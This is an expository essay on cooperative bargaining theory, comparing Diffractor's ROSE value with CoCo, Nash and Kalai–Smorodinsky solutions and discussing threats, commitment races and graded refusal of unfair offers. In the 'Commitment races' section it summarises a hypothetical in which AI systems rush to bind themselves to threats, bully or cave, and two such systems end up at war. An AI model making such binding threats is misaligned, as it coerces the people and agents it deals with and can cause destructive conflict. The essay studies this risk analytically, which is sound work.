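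The formula also lacks a uniqueness proof that Diffractor finds satisfying. The earlier argument extends to games in which both parties act, but only with much less obvious axioms.

The burst pipe example shows where the ROSE value departs from the CoCo value. While the pipe is flooding Ann's fields and Ben cannot act, she can press a button that gives him 85 and herself 5, and the ROSE value also gives him 85. Once someone repairs the gate and the pipe, his value falls to 62.5, even though he has gained options. If Ann then loses her button, her value rises from 27.5 to 50, and his falls to 40. Each change violates action monotonicity, which the uniqueness proof assumes only for Ben and only when Ann has no moves.

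### Who keeps the gain from a deal

The reservoir deal creates a gain of 40, and the ROSE value gives all of it to Ann. Ben gets no more than he would by keeping his water, apart from the extra cent Diffractor suggests adding to make him prefer the deal. The rule protects Ann from extortion, but it also prevents Ben from charging more for something she badly needs.

A reader of the post raised this problem with the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to him now, so the customer pays him one cent, however much she wants it. He can do better by calling her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he can save that dollar by not baking, so she has to promise him $1.01, which still leaves him almost no profit.

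The ROSE value never gives a party more than the highest payoff it could get in the game without payments. Diffractor considers this one of the more contentious properties, because someone who can help others enormously while gaining little themselves might deserve a large reward.

The formula's result depends on what counts as a move. Suppose the loaf is worth $5 to the customer, and the baker hands it over only if they both name the same price. Either party could then claim the whole $5 by leading with the price most favourable to them, since the follower could do no better than accept. The formula therefore gives them $2.50 each. If Ann and Ben had to agree on a price for the water in the same way, the formula would give Ann 30 and Ben 60. So the formula doesn't determine what Ben deserves for his water until someone decides whether insisting on a price is one of his moves.

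### Bargaining without a common currency

Parties often cannot pay each other in money that both value at the same rate. Diffractor handles these cases with a method that the game theorist John Harsanyi used for an earlier solution. The method starts from a point on the Pareto frontier, where the slope gives a rate at which one party's utility trades off against the other's. It uses this rate to convert both utilities into an imaginary currency, calculates the ROSE value as if the parties could pay each other in it, and converts the result back. This usually gives a pair of payoffs that the parties cannot reach. If it gives the original point, that point is a ROSE point.

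In a bargaining problem, where both parties must consent to any deal, the condition is fairly simple. Let b₁ be the most the first party could get from a deal that leaves the second no worse off than disagreement, and define b₂ in the same way. A point (x₁, x₂) is a ROSE point if it maximises λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ over the feasible set and

λ₁(b₁ − x₁) = λ₂(b₂ − x₂)

for some positive weights λ₁ and λ₂, which express the exchange rate. Both parties give up the same amount of imaginary currency compared with the best they could hope for.

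The disagreement point affects the result only by limiting b₁ and b₂. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100, neither share can be below zero, and both get nothing if they disagree. Each can get at most 100, so the ROSE point is (50, 50), the same as Nash's solution.

Now suppose that disagreement would cost Ann 100, while Ben would still get 0. Nash's solution maximises (x + 100)(100 − x), where x is Ann's share. This product is greatest at x = 0, so Ben gets everything. But Ben still cannot get more than 100, so neither party can hope for more than before, and the ROSE point stays at (50, 50).

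A better fallback does help Ann. If disagreement guarantees her 20, the most Ben can hope for is 80. The condition becomes 100 − x = 80 − (100 − x), so Ann gets 60, the same as under Nash's solution. Under the ROSE value, a party can use its own fallback to resist excessive demands, but making the other party's fallback worse may achieve nothing.

This protection depends on the limit on shares. If Ann could also pay Ben from her own savings, he could hope for as much as 200, because she would rather pay him 100 of her own money than refuse and lose slightly more. The condition would then be 100 − x = 200 − (100 − x), which gives Ann nothing, just as Nash's solution does. Threat resistance does not prevent this, because Ann suffers the loss only if she refuses.

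A similar condition appears in research on dividing losses. In *The Nash rationing problem*, Mariotti and Villar (2005) look for a counterpart to Nash's solution for problems in which people have to share a loss of utility. Their solution consists of the points that maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that make everyone's weighted losses equal. This is the condition for a ROSE point if we measure losses from b₁ and b₂. Mariotti and Villar also prove that no rule that always picks a single point satisfies the obvious reformulation of Nash's axioms. Some bargaining problems likewise have several ROSE points.

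Some games may also have no ROSE points. Diffractor's general theorem on when points of this kind exist requires a party to receive something positive even when the exchange rate gives its utility no weight. The ROSE value doesn't meet this requirement, because a party never gets more than its own highest payoff, and the value of that payoff in the imaginary currency shrinks to zero along with the weight. Diffractor hopes to repair the proof, but nobody has yet proven that every game without transferable utility has a ROSE point.

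### The coin-toss test

Instead of bargaining, two parties could toss a coin and let the winner dictate the outcome, giving each an even chance of their favourite result. We might expect a good solution to leave both at least as well off on average as the coin toss would. Whether it does so depends on what the loser of the toss gets.

In the easier version, the loser of the coin toss gets only the disagreement payoff, so each party i must get at least ½dᵢ + ½bᵢ, where dᵢ is its disagreement payoff. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, attributes this condition to Joel Sobel and calls it midpoint domination. Nash's solution meets this condition, and Hervé Moulin proved that it is the only solution that also meets Nash's requirement that removing unchosen options does not change the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also does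 at least as well as the coin toss, as Rachmilevitch (2014) notes in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*.

Diffractor uses a stricter version, in which the loser gets whatever the winner's favourite outcome leaves for them. In the example where Ann would lose 100 if they disagreed, whoever wins the toss takes the whole 100 and the other gets nothing, which Ann still prefers to losing 100. Both therefore expect 50. Nash's solution fails this test because it gives Ann 0. It passes the easier version because Ann would lose the full 100 there whenever Ben won, so her expected payoff would be 0.

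ROSE points always pass the stricter test. Suppose the first party's favourite outcome gives it b₁ and leaves c₂ for the second. A ROSE point maximises the weighted sum of payoffs, so

λ₁b₁ + λ₂c₂ ≤ λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂

Moving λ₁b₁ to the right-hand side and combining it with λ₁x₁ gives −λ₁(b₁ − x₁), which equals −λ₂(b₂ − x₂) at a ROSE point. Substituting this and dividing by λ₂ gives x₂ ≥ ½(b₂ + c₂), where ½(b₂ + c₂) is the second party's expected payoff from the coin toss. The same argument applies to the first party.

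In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, Soileau (2008) makes the coin toss part of the bargaining problem. If the parties fail to agree, the toss picks one of them to choose the outcome. That party may take its favourite, but if it likes several outcomes equally, it must pick the one the other party prefers. Neither party would accept a deal worth less to it than the toss, so Soileau discards all such deals and then applies the same test to those that remain. Each round at least halves each party's remaining range of payoffs, so repeating the process leaves a single payoff for each party.

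This procedure always gives a unique answer, but only the first round uses the threat the parties actually face. In later rounds, the imagined winner can choose only from the deals that survived the earlier rounds. Soileau justifies this with Nash's condition that removing unchosen options should not change the solution.

The stricter test also has consequences that some people would consider unfair. Suppose Ann and Ben have 200 units of water to divide. Ann can use all 200, but Ben can use only 100. Each unit they can use is worth 1 to them, and both get nothing if they disagree. If Ann wins the toss, she takes all 200, and if Ben wins, he takes 100 and leaves her the other 100. Their expected payoffs are 150 and 50, which is also the ROSE point. Ann gets three times as much as Ben because she can use more water, even though no one has made a threat. Nash's solution gives them 100 each.

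### More than two parties

The Shapley value is the usual way to divide a joint gain among many parties. The parties join a group one at a time, and each gets the amount it adds to the group's worth, averaged over all possible orders of joining. This requires measuring the worth of each possible group. Diffractor first tried to do this with the two-party ROSE formula, treating the group as one party and everyone else as the other.

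This method fails in an example where two people share a house with a bomb, which counts as a party. Each person values the house at 10 and gets 0 if the bomb explodes. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it does not, so it needs a payment of 1 to do as well by not exploding. The largest total payoff is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19, and the bomb's maximin value is 0 because it can always explode.

If the bomb joins the group first or last, it adds 0 to the group's worth. If it joins when one housemate is already in the group, it lowers the group's worth by 1, because the group, instead of the opposing side, now has to give up value to keep it from exploding. The three positions are equally likely, so the bomb's average contribution is −⅓. As the number of housemates grows, this average approaches −1. The bomb would rather explode than accept a negative value, so the proposed agreement fails.

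To fix this, Diffractor stopped sorting everyone into two sides and ranked the parties individually. Number them from 1 to n in the order they move. Let W(a, b) be the worth of the group running from party a to party b once every party before b has acted. When the group includes the last party, its worth is simply the largest total its members can reach:

W(a, n) = max over party n's actions of (uₐ + … + uₙ)

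Otherwise, it is the worth of the group with the next party added, minus what that party could have obtained by itself:

W(a, b) = max over party b's actions of [W(a, b + 1) − W(b + 1, b + 1)]

Party 1 gets W(1, 1). Each later party b gets the highest possible W(1, b) minus the highest possible W(1, b − 1), so it keeps whatever it adds to the parties before it. Averaging these payoffs over all orders of the parties gives the ROSE value, which matches the earlier formula when there are two parties.

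The bomb can now demand payment from every party that moves after it, and it no longer burdens the side it joins. It gets exactly 0 in all six orders of the two housemates and the bomb. Each housemate gets 10 in three orders and 9 in the other three, for an average of 9.5, so they share the cost equally.

According to Diffractor, the many-party value satisfies maximin dominance, threat resistance, redundancy invariance and Pareto optimality. It treats identical parties equally, and small changes in payoffs have only small effects on it. Diffractor found the equations partly by trial and error rather than deriving them from these properties. One requirement was that adding a party with no choices and no payoff should not affect anyone else, which the Shapley version also satisfies. Unlike the Shapley version, the new equations also gave every party at least its maximin value.

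The number of orders grows from six with three parties to more than 3.6 million with ten. Diffractor suggests estimating the average from a random sample of orders, but asks for an efficient way to calculate the result for even one order. ProgramCrafter (2024), in *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, proposes giving different sequences of moves different weights, but does not know what the weights should be. The ROSE value also assumes that all parties know each other's payoffs. The CoCo value can handle private information without making anyone wish they knew less, and Diffractor leaves open whether the ROSE value can be extended to do the same.

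## Threats that still pay, and what counts as a threat

The ROSE value ignores harm that a party suffers whatever it does, but it can still reward conditional threats, which harm the other party only if it makes particular choices. Suppose a well lies between Ann's land and Ben's. Ben has the only pump, so he can take most of the water or share it. Ann's only option is to pay him.

| Ben's choice | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
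|---|---|---|
| Grab | 20 | 70 |
| Share | 50 | 35 |

Grabbing is Ben's favourite option and also produces the largest total, 90, so Ann has no reason to pay him to do something else. The ROSE value is 20 for Ann and 70 for Ben.

### A threat the ROSE value rewards

Suppose Ann can rig the pump so that it breaks if Ben runs it hard enough to grab the water. This cuts his payoff from grabbing to 30 and changes nothing else. If Ann leads and rigs the pump, Ben does best by sharing, which gives him 35 out of a total of 85, the largest still available. Ann can therefore extract 85 − 35 = 50, compared with 90 − 70 = 20 if she couldn't rig the pump. Ben can still extract 70 when he leads, because he can grab the water and Ann gains nothing by breaking the pump afterwards. The ROSE value is therefore 45 + ½(50 − 70) = 35 for Ann and 55 for Ben. Ben still grabs the water and Ann leaves the pump alone,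 but he now pays her 15.

Ann would gain nothing from a device that cut Ben's payoff by 40 whatever he did, since he would still prefer to grab. The rigged pump works because it doesn't reduce his payoff if he makes the choice she wants.

More damage helps her only up to a point:

| Ben's payoff from grabbing with the pump rigged | Most Ann can extract by leading | Ann's ROSE value | Ben's ROSE value |
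|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 40 | 45 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| 35 | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| 30 | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| −1,000 | 50 | 35 | 55 |

Once grabbing is worth no more to Ben than sharing, he would share anyway, so further damage makes no difference. Ann can extract at most 50, which is also her highest payoff in the game without payments. However badly she can hurt Ben, what she could want from him limits her gain.

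Ann's CoCo value also stops rising in this game, at 52.5, because Ben can always avoid the damage by sharing. If Ann can also destroy some of Ben's payoff whatever he does, each unit she can destroy adds half a unit to her CoCo value but leaves her ROSE value at 35.

So the ROSE value does not fully remove the incentive to arm. Ann would pay up to 15 for the means to rig the pump, though she has no reason to pay extra for a more destructive device. If each party could attach such harm to every response except the one it wanted, each would get its favourite payoff when leading. Diffractor observes that the result would then be close to tossing a coin to decide who dictates the outcome.

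Diffractor later claimed in a comment to have found a solution that resists conditional threats, then added that this solution had failed but a different candidate "provably evades" the problem. The second candidate still needed a lot of work. Diffractor's profile in December 2024 listed later posts on decision theory and optimisation, but none presented this solution or its proof, so readers have had no way to check the claim.

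Any such solution has trouble distinguishing extortion from the protection of property. Suppose the well is in Ann's garden and Ben has been climbing over the fence to use it. Rigging the pump now looks less like extortion and more like fitting a lock. But the payoffs could be the same as in the original story, and a rule based only on payoffs would then have to treat the two cases alike. If the rule disregards the rigging when it is extortion, it must also disregard it when it protects Ann's well.

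### Rocks, boulders and sellers

We have been treating a threat as a declared harmful action that a party would take only to change what the other party does. To apply this definition, we have to know what the harm is measured against and what the party would have done otherwise, which are not always obvious.

Suppose someone has to divide $10 with you and sends a rock marked "threat" in her place. Its label says you can take $1 and leave her $9, or neither of you gets anything. Taking the dollar seems sensible because the offer can't change, but if people usually give in to rocks, everyone has a reason to send one. A company does something similar when it assigns complaints to a clerk who has no authority to offer refunds.

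Like a rock sent to make you give in, a boulder rolling towards your car will not respond to anything you do, but you should still swerve. The difference is that nobody set the boulder rolling to make you swerve. To tell such cases apart, we can ask whether the same thing would have happened if everyone had known that you never give in. The boulder would still have rolled, but nobody would have sent the rock.

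This test requires some knowledge of how the situation came about. If people can secretly push boulders down the hill, a driver who cannot tell planted boulders from natural ones has to treat them alike. Swerving rewards whoever plants them, but not swerving means getting hit by the natural ones. The better policy depends on how common each kind is and how many people would start planting boulders if drivers swerved.

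By this test, an ordinary seller can also be making a threat. Suppose a house is worth $14,000 to its owner, and she turns down $15,000 because she hopes to get $16,000. If she knew that the buyer would never raise his offer, she would accept the $15,000. Her refusal hurts them both and makes sense only as a way to change his behaviour, so it counts as a threat. Most people would disagree, because the house is hers and the buyer would not have it if they had never met.

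Refusing unfair offers raises the same problem. Someone who rejects $4 out of $10 loses $4 and costs the other person $6, and does so only to get better offers. If we say this is not a threat because the offer was unfair, we need to know which offers are fair before we can tell what counts as a threat, so we cannot use that definition to find the fair split.

The verdicts differ because they use different baselines. One is what a party would do if it cared only about its own payoff from now on. Another is what would happen if everyone knew the target never gave in, and a third is what would happen if the parties had no dealings with each other.

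| Is it a threat? | Compared with self-interest from now on | Compared with a target who never gives in | Compared with no dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock that offers you $1 of $10 | No | Yes | No |
| A boulder that would have rolled anyway | No | No | No |
| Turning down a profitable price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejecting $4 of $10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben keeping his reservoir water unless Ann pays | No | No | No |
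| Ben destroying Ann's harvest unless she pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no dealings" baseline probably comes closest to how people ordinarily use the word "threat". But it gives no answer when the parties cannot avoid affecting each other. We can't say who would get the water from the well if Ann and Ben had nothing to do with each other unless we decide who owns it, and the payoffs do not specify that.

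Schelling's advice that victims make themselves hard to reach suggests a more practical test, which is whether the recipient would have been better off if the message had never arrived. Suppose a customer tells a supplier that it will leave unless prices fall by 5%. If the customer has found a cheaper supplier, it would have left anyway, so the supplier benefits from hearing about it. If the customer has no alternative and committed itself to leaving just to get a better deal, the supplier would have been better off without the message. This test separates warnings from threats fairly well, but it still classes the house seller's refusal as a threat, since the buyer would prefer that she had never been able to announce it.

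### The baker's sunk costs

The ROSE value gives the baker in the earlier example only one cent for a loaf he has already baked. If bakers expect this, they won't bake unless the customer first promises to cover the $1 cost of ingredients, which brings the price to $1.01.

Such an agreement becomes more complicated if she does not know whether she will want the bread. If there is a 50% chance that she will, she can pay $1.01 every day or $2.02 only on the days when she wants a loaf. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a loaf will be worth $5 to her, a 25% chance that it will be worth $1.50, and a 50% chance that it will be worth nothing. She would not pay $2.02 for a loaf worth $1.50, but she could pay $1.50 on those days and $2.54 on the days when a loaf is worth $5, which still averages $1.01 a day. Many other price schedules have the same average, and on any given day she would prefer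 one under which she paid less that day.

Agreeing in advance also helps the baker only if the buyer's promise is binding. Once the loaf is baked, the buyer would do better to offer a cent instead of the promised $2.02, and under the ROSE value a new negotiation would set the price at a cent. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A rule that protects buyers from sellers' refusals can leave sellers unprotected after they have invested, unless something enforces the earlier agreement.

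### Choosing between several ROSE points

A further difficulty is that a bargaining problem can have several ROSE points when utility is not transferable, meaning the parties cannot pay each other. Suppose Ann's favourite outcome gives her 100 and Ben 0, Ben's gives him 100 and Ann 0, and a compromise gives them 80 each. They can also agree to a lottery over these outcomes. If they don't agree, both get 0.

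The compromise is a ROSE point, but so are (87.5, 50) and (50, 87.5). To reach (87.5, 50), they could hold a lottery with a 5/8 chance of the compromise and a 3/8 chance of Ann's favourite outcome. At this point on the Pareto frontier, a unit of Ann's utility trades for four of Ben's. She is 12.5 short of her maximum and he is 50 short of his, so their losses are equal at that exchange rate. If Ann argues for (87.5, 50) and Ben for (50, 87.5), they still have to bargain over which ROSE point to choose.

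Diffractor suggests that the parties bargain again, over which ROSE point to choose. Every ROSE point gives each of them at least 50, so they can agree that both will get at least that much if the second round fails. This moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (50, 50), which also limits how much each can demand. The new problem also has three ROSE points, each giving both parties at least 68.75. A third round raises this minimum to about 75.8, and further rounds bring it toward 80. In this example, the parties could stop after a few rounds with little left to dispute.

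Diffractor expects the disagreement point to approach the Pareto frontier quickly in general, but has not proved it. Diffractor also does not know how the method would work with more than two parties. Harsanyi had a similar idea for choosing between several CoCo solutions in games without transferable utility. The CoCo value does give a single answer in simple bargaining problems.

The method also relies on both parties accepting the new minimum after each round. Ann could instead commit before the first round to accept only (87.5, 50). If Ben learns of this before making his own commitment, his best response is to give in. If he has already committed to (50, 87.5), they both get nothing.

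### Who moves first?

The game of Chicken shows the same difficulty in a simpler form. Suppose these are the payoffs, with Ann's listed first:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If Ann moves first and goes straight, Ben does best by swerving, and she gets 5. But before she moves, Ben could adopt a policy of going straight whatever she does. If Ann knows this, she does best by swerving, so he gets 5 even though she acts first. Ann could make his policy pointless by deciding in advance to go straight whatever policy he adopts. Ben could then adopt a rule for responding to decisions like that one, and so on.

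There is no natural last step, because at each level one party can commit to hurting the other unless the other gives in, and the threatened party would have been better off not knowing about the commitment. The order of events does not provide a last step either, because a policy that Ben adopts today can affect what Ann does before he has to act on it.

A resolution to ignore threats does not settle it either. Suppose both drivers have made one. Ann announces that she is going straight. Ben proposes tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and adds that he will go straight if she refuses. Going straight would hurt him as well as her, so Ann concludes that he is only trying to change her behaviour, and she ignores him. Ben reaches the same conclusion about her announcement. Both go straight and lose 100. Each believes that the other made the threat, because each uses their own plan as the baseline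 for judging the other's.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose solely by expected consequences, without caring how a situation came about, may rush to bind themselves before they have thought enough. Such an agent is a bully because it makes threats whenever it expects them to work, and a coward because it gives in to any credible threat unless it has enough reason to worry about its reputation. If two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other.

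An agent commits "first" here if it does so before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it knows little, even though both would benefit if they waited and learned more.

The result can be disastrous if both sides commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet and end up at war, though neither set out to exploit anyone.

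The earlier example of 200 units of water, of which Ben can use only 100, shows how this could happen. Nash's solution gives Ann and Ben 100 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about 133 and Ben about 67. If Ann is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to Nash's, their demands total about 233. Each regards the other as a bully, and if both would rather fight than accept less, they waste the water.

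One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before working out which commitments are wise. Another objection is that people today seldom carry out threats that would also hurt themselves. He answers that humans do fight more under anarchy, and that AI systems may find it much easier to bind themselves because they can change their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she had no way to bind herself to do it. He presents these arguments tentatively and is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

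According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), AI systems could use credible commitments to cooperate on condition that others do the same, but they could also lock themselves into incompatible demands.

### Can the parties avoid a race?

One defence is to avoid learning about the other player's commitments. If Ben wears a blindfold in Chicken and Ann knows it, she gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. But Ben also can't see whether he needs to swerve. If both wear blindfolds and each wrongly believes the other is watching, they may both throw out their steering wheels and crash.

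A more common answer is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair offers just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by making them. An opponent who understands this policy and cares only about its own payoff will make a fair offer. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why we should expect the opponent to respond to the policy at all. A party adopts such a policy so that others cannot influence its demand, and its opponent may have committed unconditionally to an unfair demand for the same reason.

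The policy would also work if nearly every capable agent adopted it and agreed on what was fair. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents may have to bargain before they become very capable, and two agents who accept the same theory of rational choice can still differ in their evidence and how they model the situation. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

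Another proposal is that agents should be updateless and follow the policy that looked best before they learned the facts of their situation. An updateless agent does not have to rush into a crude commitment, because it can think for longer and then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, while disregarding information that would weaken its position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, if agents can act this way and show others that they do. But if both agents disregard each other's demands, they are again choosing at the same time in Chicken.

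Each driver's choice then depends on what they expected the other to do beforehand. Let q be the probability Ann assigns to Ben swerving. Her expected payoff is 5q − 100(1 − q) if she goes straight and −(1 − q) if she swerves, so going straight is better for her only if q is greater than 99/104, or about 95%. If both drivers are more confident than that that the other will swerve, they crash, even though each made the best choice given their beliefs. A crash is terrible for both, but it does not show that either of them reasoned badly.

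The same calculation gives some grounds for optimism, because in this game Ann should go straight only if she is very sure that Ben will give in. If even one driver in ten were known to go straight regardless, she would do better to swerve. Aggressive commitments become more attractive when a crash does less harm or winning is worth more. If Ann lost only 2 in a crash instead of 100, she would go straight whenever she thought Ben's chance of swerving was above one in six.

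DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed. An agent with extreme values, or one that is very confident that others will back down, might still find the risk worthwhile. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarises later work by DiGiovanni and colleagues. The main result is that agents who can see enough of each other's reasoning have their own incentives to avoid the most catastrophic bargaining failures.

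## Refusing unfair splits when the parties disagree about fairness

A party that never gives in to threats still needs some idea of what it is owed, and two such parties can disagree about this. Suppose Ann and Ben have both given up threats. Ann thinks the ROSE value is the fair way to price the reservoir water, which would leave her with 50 and Ben with 40. Ben prefers the CoCo value with his destructive power left out, which would leave her with 30 and him with 60. Their claims add up to 110, but releasing the water produces only 90. If both refuse to take less than they think they are owed, Ben keeps the water, and they lose 40 between them although nobody has threatened anyone.

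### Bargains that cost both sides

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), proposes a way to avoid part of this loss. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players play four rounds and can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. Cooperating in every round gives them (12, 12), and defecting in every round gives them (8, 8).

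Suppose you consider (12, 12) fair, but the other player will cooperate in only three of the four rounds. If you go along with this, you get 9 and they get 14. If you refuse, you both get 8. Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because otherwise anyone who can read your code will offer you this bargain and nothing better.

He then considers a player who honestly disagrees with you and thinks (11, 13) is fair. (With these payoffs, the other player could get at most 12⅔ when you get 11, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.) If you accept (11, 13), you reward people for holding convenient views about fairness. But you could safely accept (10, 11). The other player would then get less than the 12 they would get under your standard, so they gain nothing by disagreeing. They can accept it for the same reason, since you get less than the 11 they thought you deserved. Both of you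 still get more than 8.

Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other player also ends up worse off than at the point you consider fair. He suggests preparing a series of bargains that get steadily less fair to you and steadily worse for the other player, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with your payoff first. The other player prepares a similar series, starting from the point they consider fair. Unless one of you has a very skewed idea of fairness, you should be able to meet in between.

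The proposal starts from a given fair point and includes no method for finding it. Whether it deters unfair demands also depends on the other side's alternatives. Offering a customer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter them if a seller next door makes the same offer, because they can buy half from each and get all the paperclips they wanted for less money.

### How often to refuse

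A reader of the post suggested using chance instead of a series of worse bargains. This leads to graded refusal, which means rejecting an unfair offer with a probability just high enough that the proposer does not benefit from making it.

Suppose two people are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. You consider 50 each fair, and the other person demands 60. If you accept with probability p, they get 60p on average. They could have had 50 by asking for it, so demanding 60 leaves them worse off if 60p is less than 50. To deter the demand, you would therefore accept with a probability just under 5/6. If you accept with probability 0.8, they get 48 on average and you get 32, so a fifth of the value is wasted.

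In general, if the other side's fair share is f and they demand d, you accept with probability

p < f/d

| Demand | Limit on your acceptance probability | Your expected payoff at the limit | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.91 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

At the limit, the demander expects 50 whatever they ask for. To make greedier demands strictly worse for them, you have to go further below the limit as the demand grows.

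Refusing every unfair offer would also deter people who care only about their own payoff. But if the other person makes one anyway, perhaps because they think it is fair, you would always get nothing. Graded refusal lets you keep most of the value when the disagreement is small. It still requires a commitment, because once someone has offered you 40, always accepting it gets you more than refusing it one time in six.

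The formula changes if the demander has something to fall back on. If they get t without a deal, the condition becomes

p < (f − t)/(d − t)

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's fair share is 12, but they demand 13, and they get 8 if you refuse. The highest probability with which you can accept is therefore 4/5. At that probability, they expect 12 and you expect 10.4.

Graded refusal helps less in Ann and Ben's disagreement over the water. Ben thinks Ann should get 30, and she demands 50. She has 10 to fall back on, so he can accept just under half the time. But Ann thinks Ben's fair share is 40, which he already gets by keeping his water. If he demands 60, the limit on how often she can accept is (40 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0, so she has to refuse every time, as would anyone who thinks the other side should gain nothing from the deal.

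### When the other side doubts that you will refuse

So far, the demander has known your policy. Suppose instead that they assign probability q to your following it, and otherwise expect you to accept anything. They lose the demand only if you follow the policy and also refuse, so they expect

d[1 − q(1 − p)]

This is less than their fair share f when

q(1 − p) > 1 − f/d

For a demand of 60 against a fair share of 50, the right-hand side is 1/6.

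| Demander's credence q | Limit on your acceptance probability | Average waste if they demand 60 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 67 |

If the other party is only half convinced (q = 1/2), you have to refuse one time in three instead of one time in six to deter the demand. A less predictable refuser has to refuse more often, and so wastes more when the other party makes the demand anyway. If q is below 1/6, even refusing every time would not deter the demand.

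Greedier demands are harder to deter. A refuser who never accepts an unfair offer deters a demand for 60 if q is above 1/6, but deters a demand for 90 only if q is above 4/9. A refuser who accepts a demand for 60 with a probability just under 5/6 deters it only if the demander is almost certain that the refuser follows this policy. If that probability is 0.8, the demander must be more than 83% sure. The formula assumes that the demander knows the policy and doubts only whether the refuser follows it, so it doesn't cover the further problems caused by misreading a policy.

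### Can people profit from a self-serving idea of fairness?

Professing a convenient idea of fairness does not help someone who makes demands of a known follower of graded refusal, which answers an obvious objection to the policy. Demanding 60 brings them less than 50 on average, whether or not they believe 60 is fair.

Announcing a view of what is fair can help the refuser. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 and Ben makes the offer. Ann announces that 60 for her and 40 for him would be fair, and that she will follow graded refusal on that basis. She will refuse offers below 60 often enough that Ben expects less than 40 from any of them. If he cares only about his payoff, he offers her 60.

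But Ben gives up very little if he offers 50 anyway. Ann accepts that with a probability just under 4/5, so each of them expects just under 40. Ben would have got 40 by giving in, while Ann could have had 50 by adopting his standard. If Ben always offers what he considers fair, and Ann knows this, she loses about 10 by announcing her own standard. Graded refusal therefore makes a self-serving standard unprofitable only if neither side adjusts its policy to the other's claims. Yudkowsky gives a related warning against adjusting your concessions to the other party in a way that rewards skewed claims.

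The objection is stronger if some people accept unfair splits. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one participant imagines a population in which most people insist on the fair split but a few accept a worse one. If refusals reduce the demander's payoff too little, everyone has a reason to adopt the greedier standard to take advantage of those few. When two people with greedy standards meet, they destroy a great deal of value. The formula above covers this case if we treat q as the share of people who follow the policy. If a quarter of the population accepts anything, the others must accept a demand for 60 less than 78% of the time to make the demand unprofitable.

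### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

In the same discussion, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful outcome, in which each player gets the amount the other says is fair for them. If you think (12, 12) is fair and the other player thinks (11, 13) is fair, you get 11 and they get 12, which is better for both of you than (10, 11). If two people are dividing 100 and one wants an equal split while the other wants 60, the first gets 40, the second gets 50, and 10 is wasted.

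Under Armstrong's proposal, a player's claim about what is fair affects only what the other player gets, so exaggerating neither raises nor lowers the player's own payoff. Another commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff but, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other player. A pirate can therefore name a tiny share for the other player and lose nothing. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the pirate's own payoff falls as the split moves further from the other player's idea of fairness, so even a small penalty discourages exaggeration.

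When players can freely claim what is fair, they can also easily threaten each other by promising to name a better share for anyone who does what they want and a worse one for anyone who doesn't. Armstrong's outcome usually leaves value unclaimed, so the players have a reason to keep negotiating, and he acknowledged that blackmail is possible at that stage. One reply was that every procedure has this problem, since even if a coin toss picks a dictator, the players can promise beforehand to be better or worse dictators.

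The two proposals differ in how much of the total value the players give up when they disagree. Armstrong's scheme imposes no penalty beyond the gap between their claims, while Yudkowsky's adds one to discourage greed. This penalty can be very small if the players trust each other's policies, which brings the result close to Armstrong's, but it needs to be larger if they might make mistakes or be dealing with pirates.

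Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, formalizes Yudkowsky's idea for any number of players and calls it "nonexploited bargaining". Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, though it may be happy to exploit others. The procedure considers only the outcomes in every player's fair set and picks one where switching to another of these outcomes cannot make any player better off without making someone else worse off.

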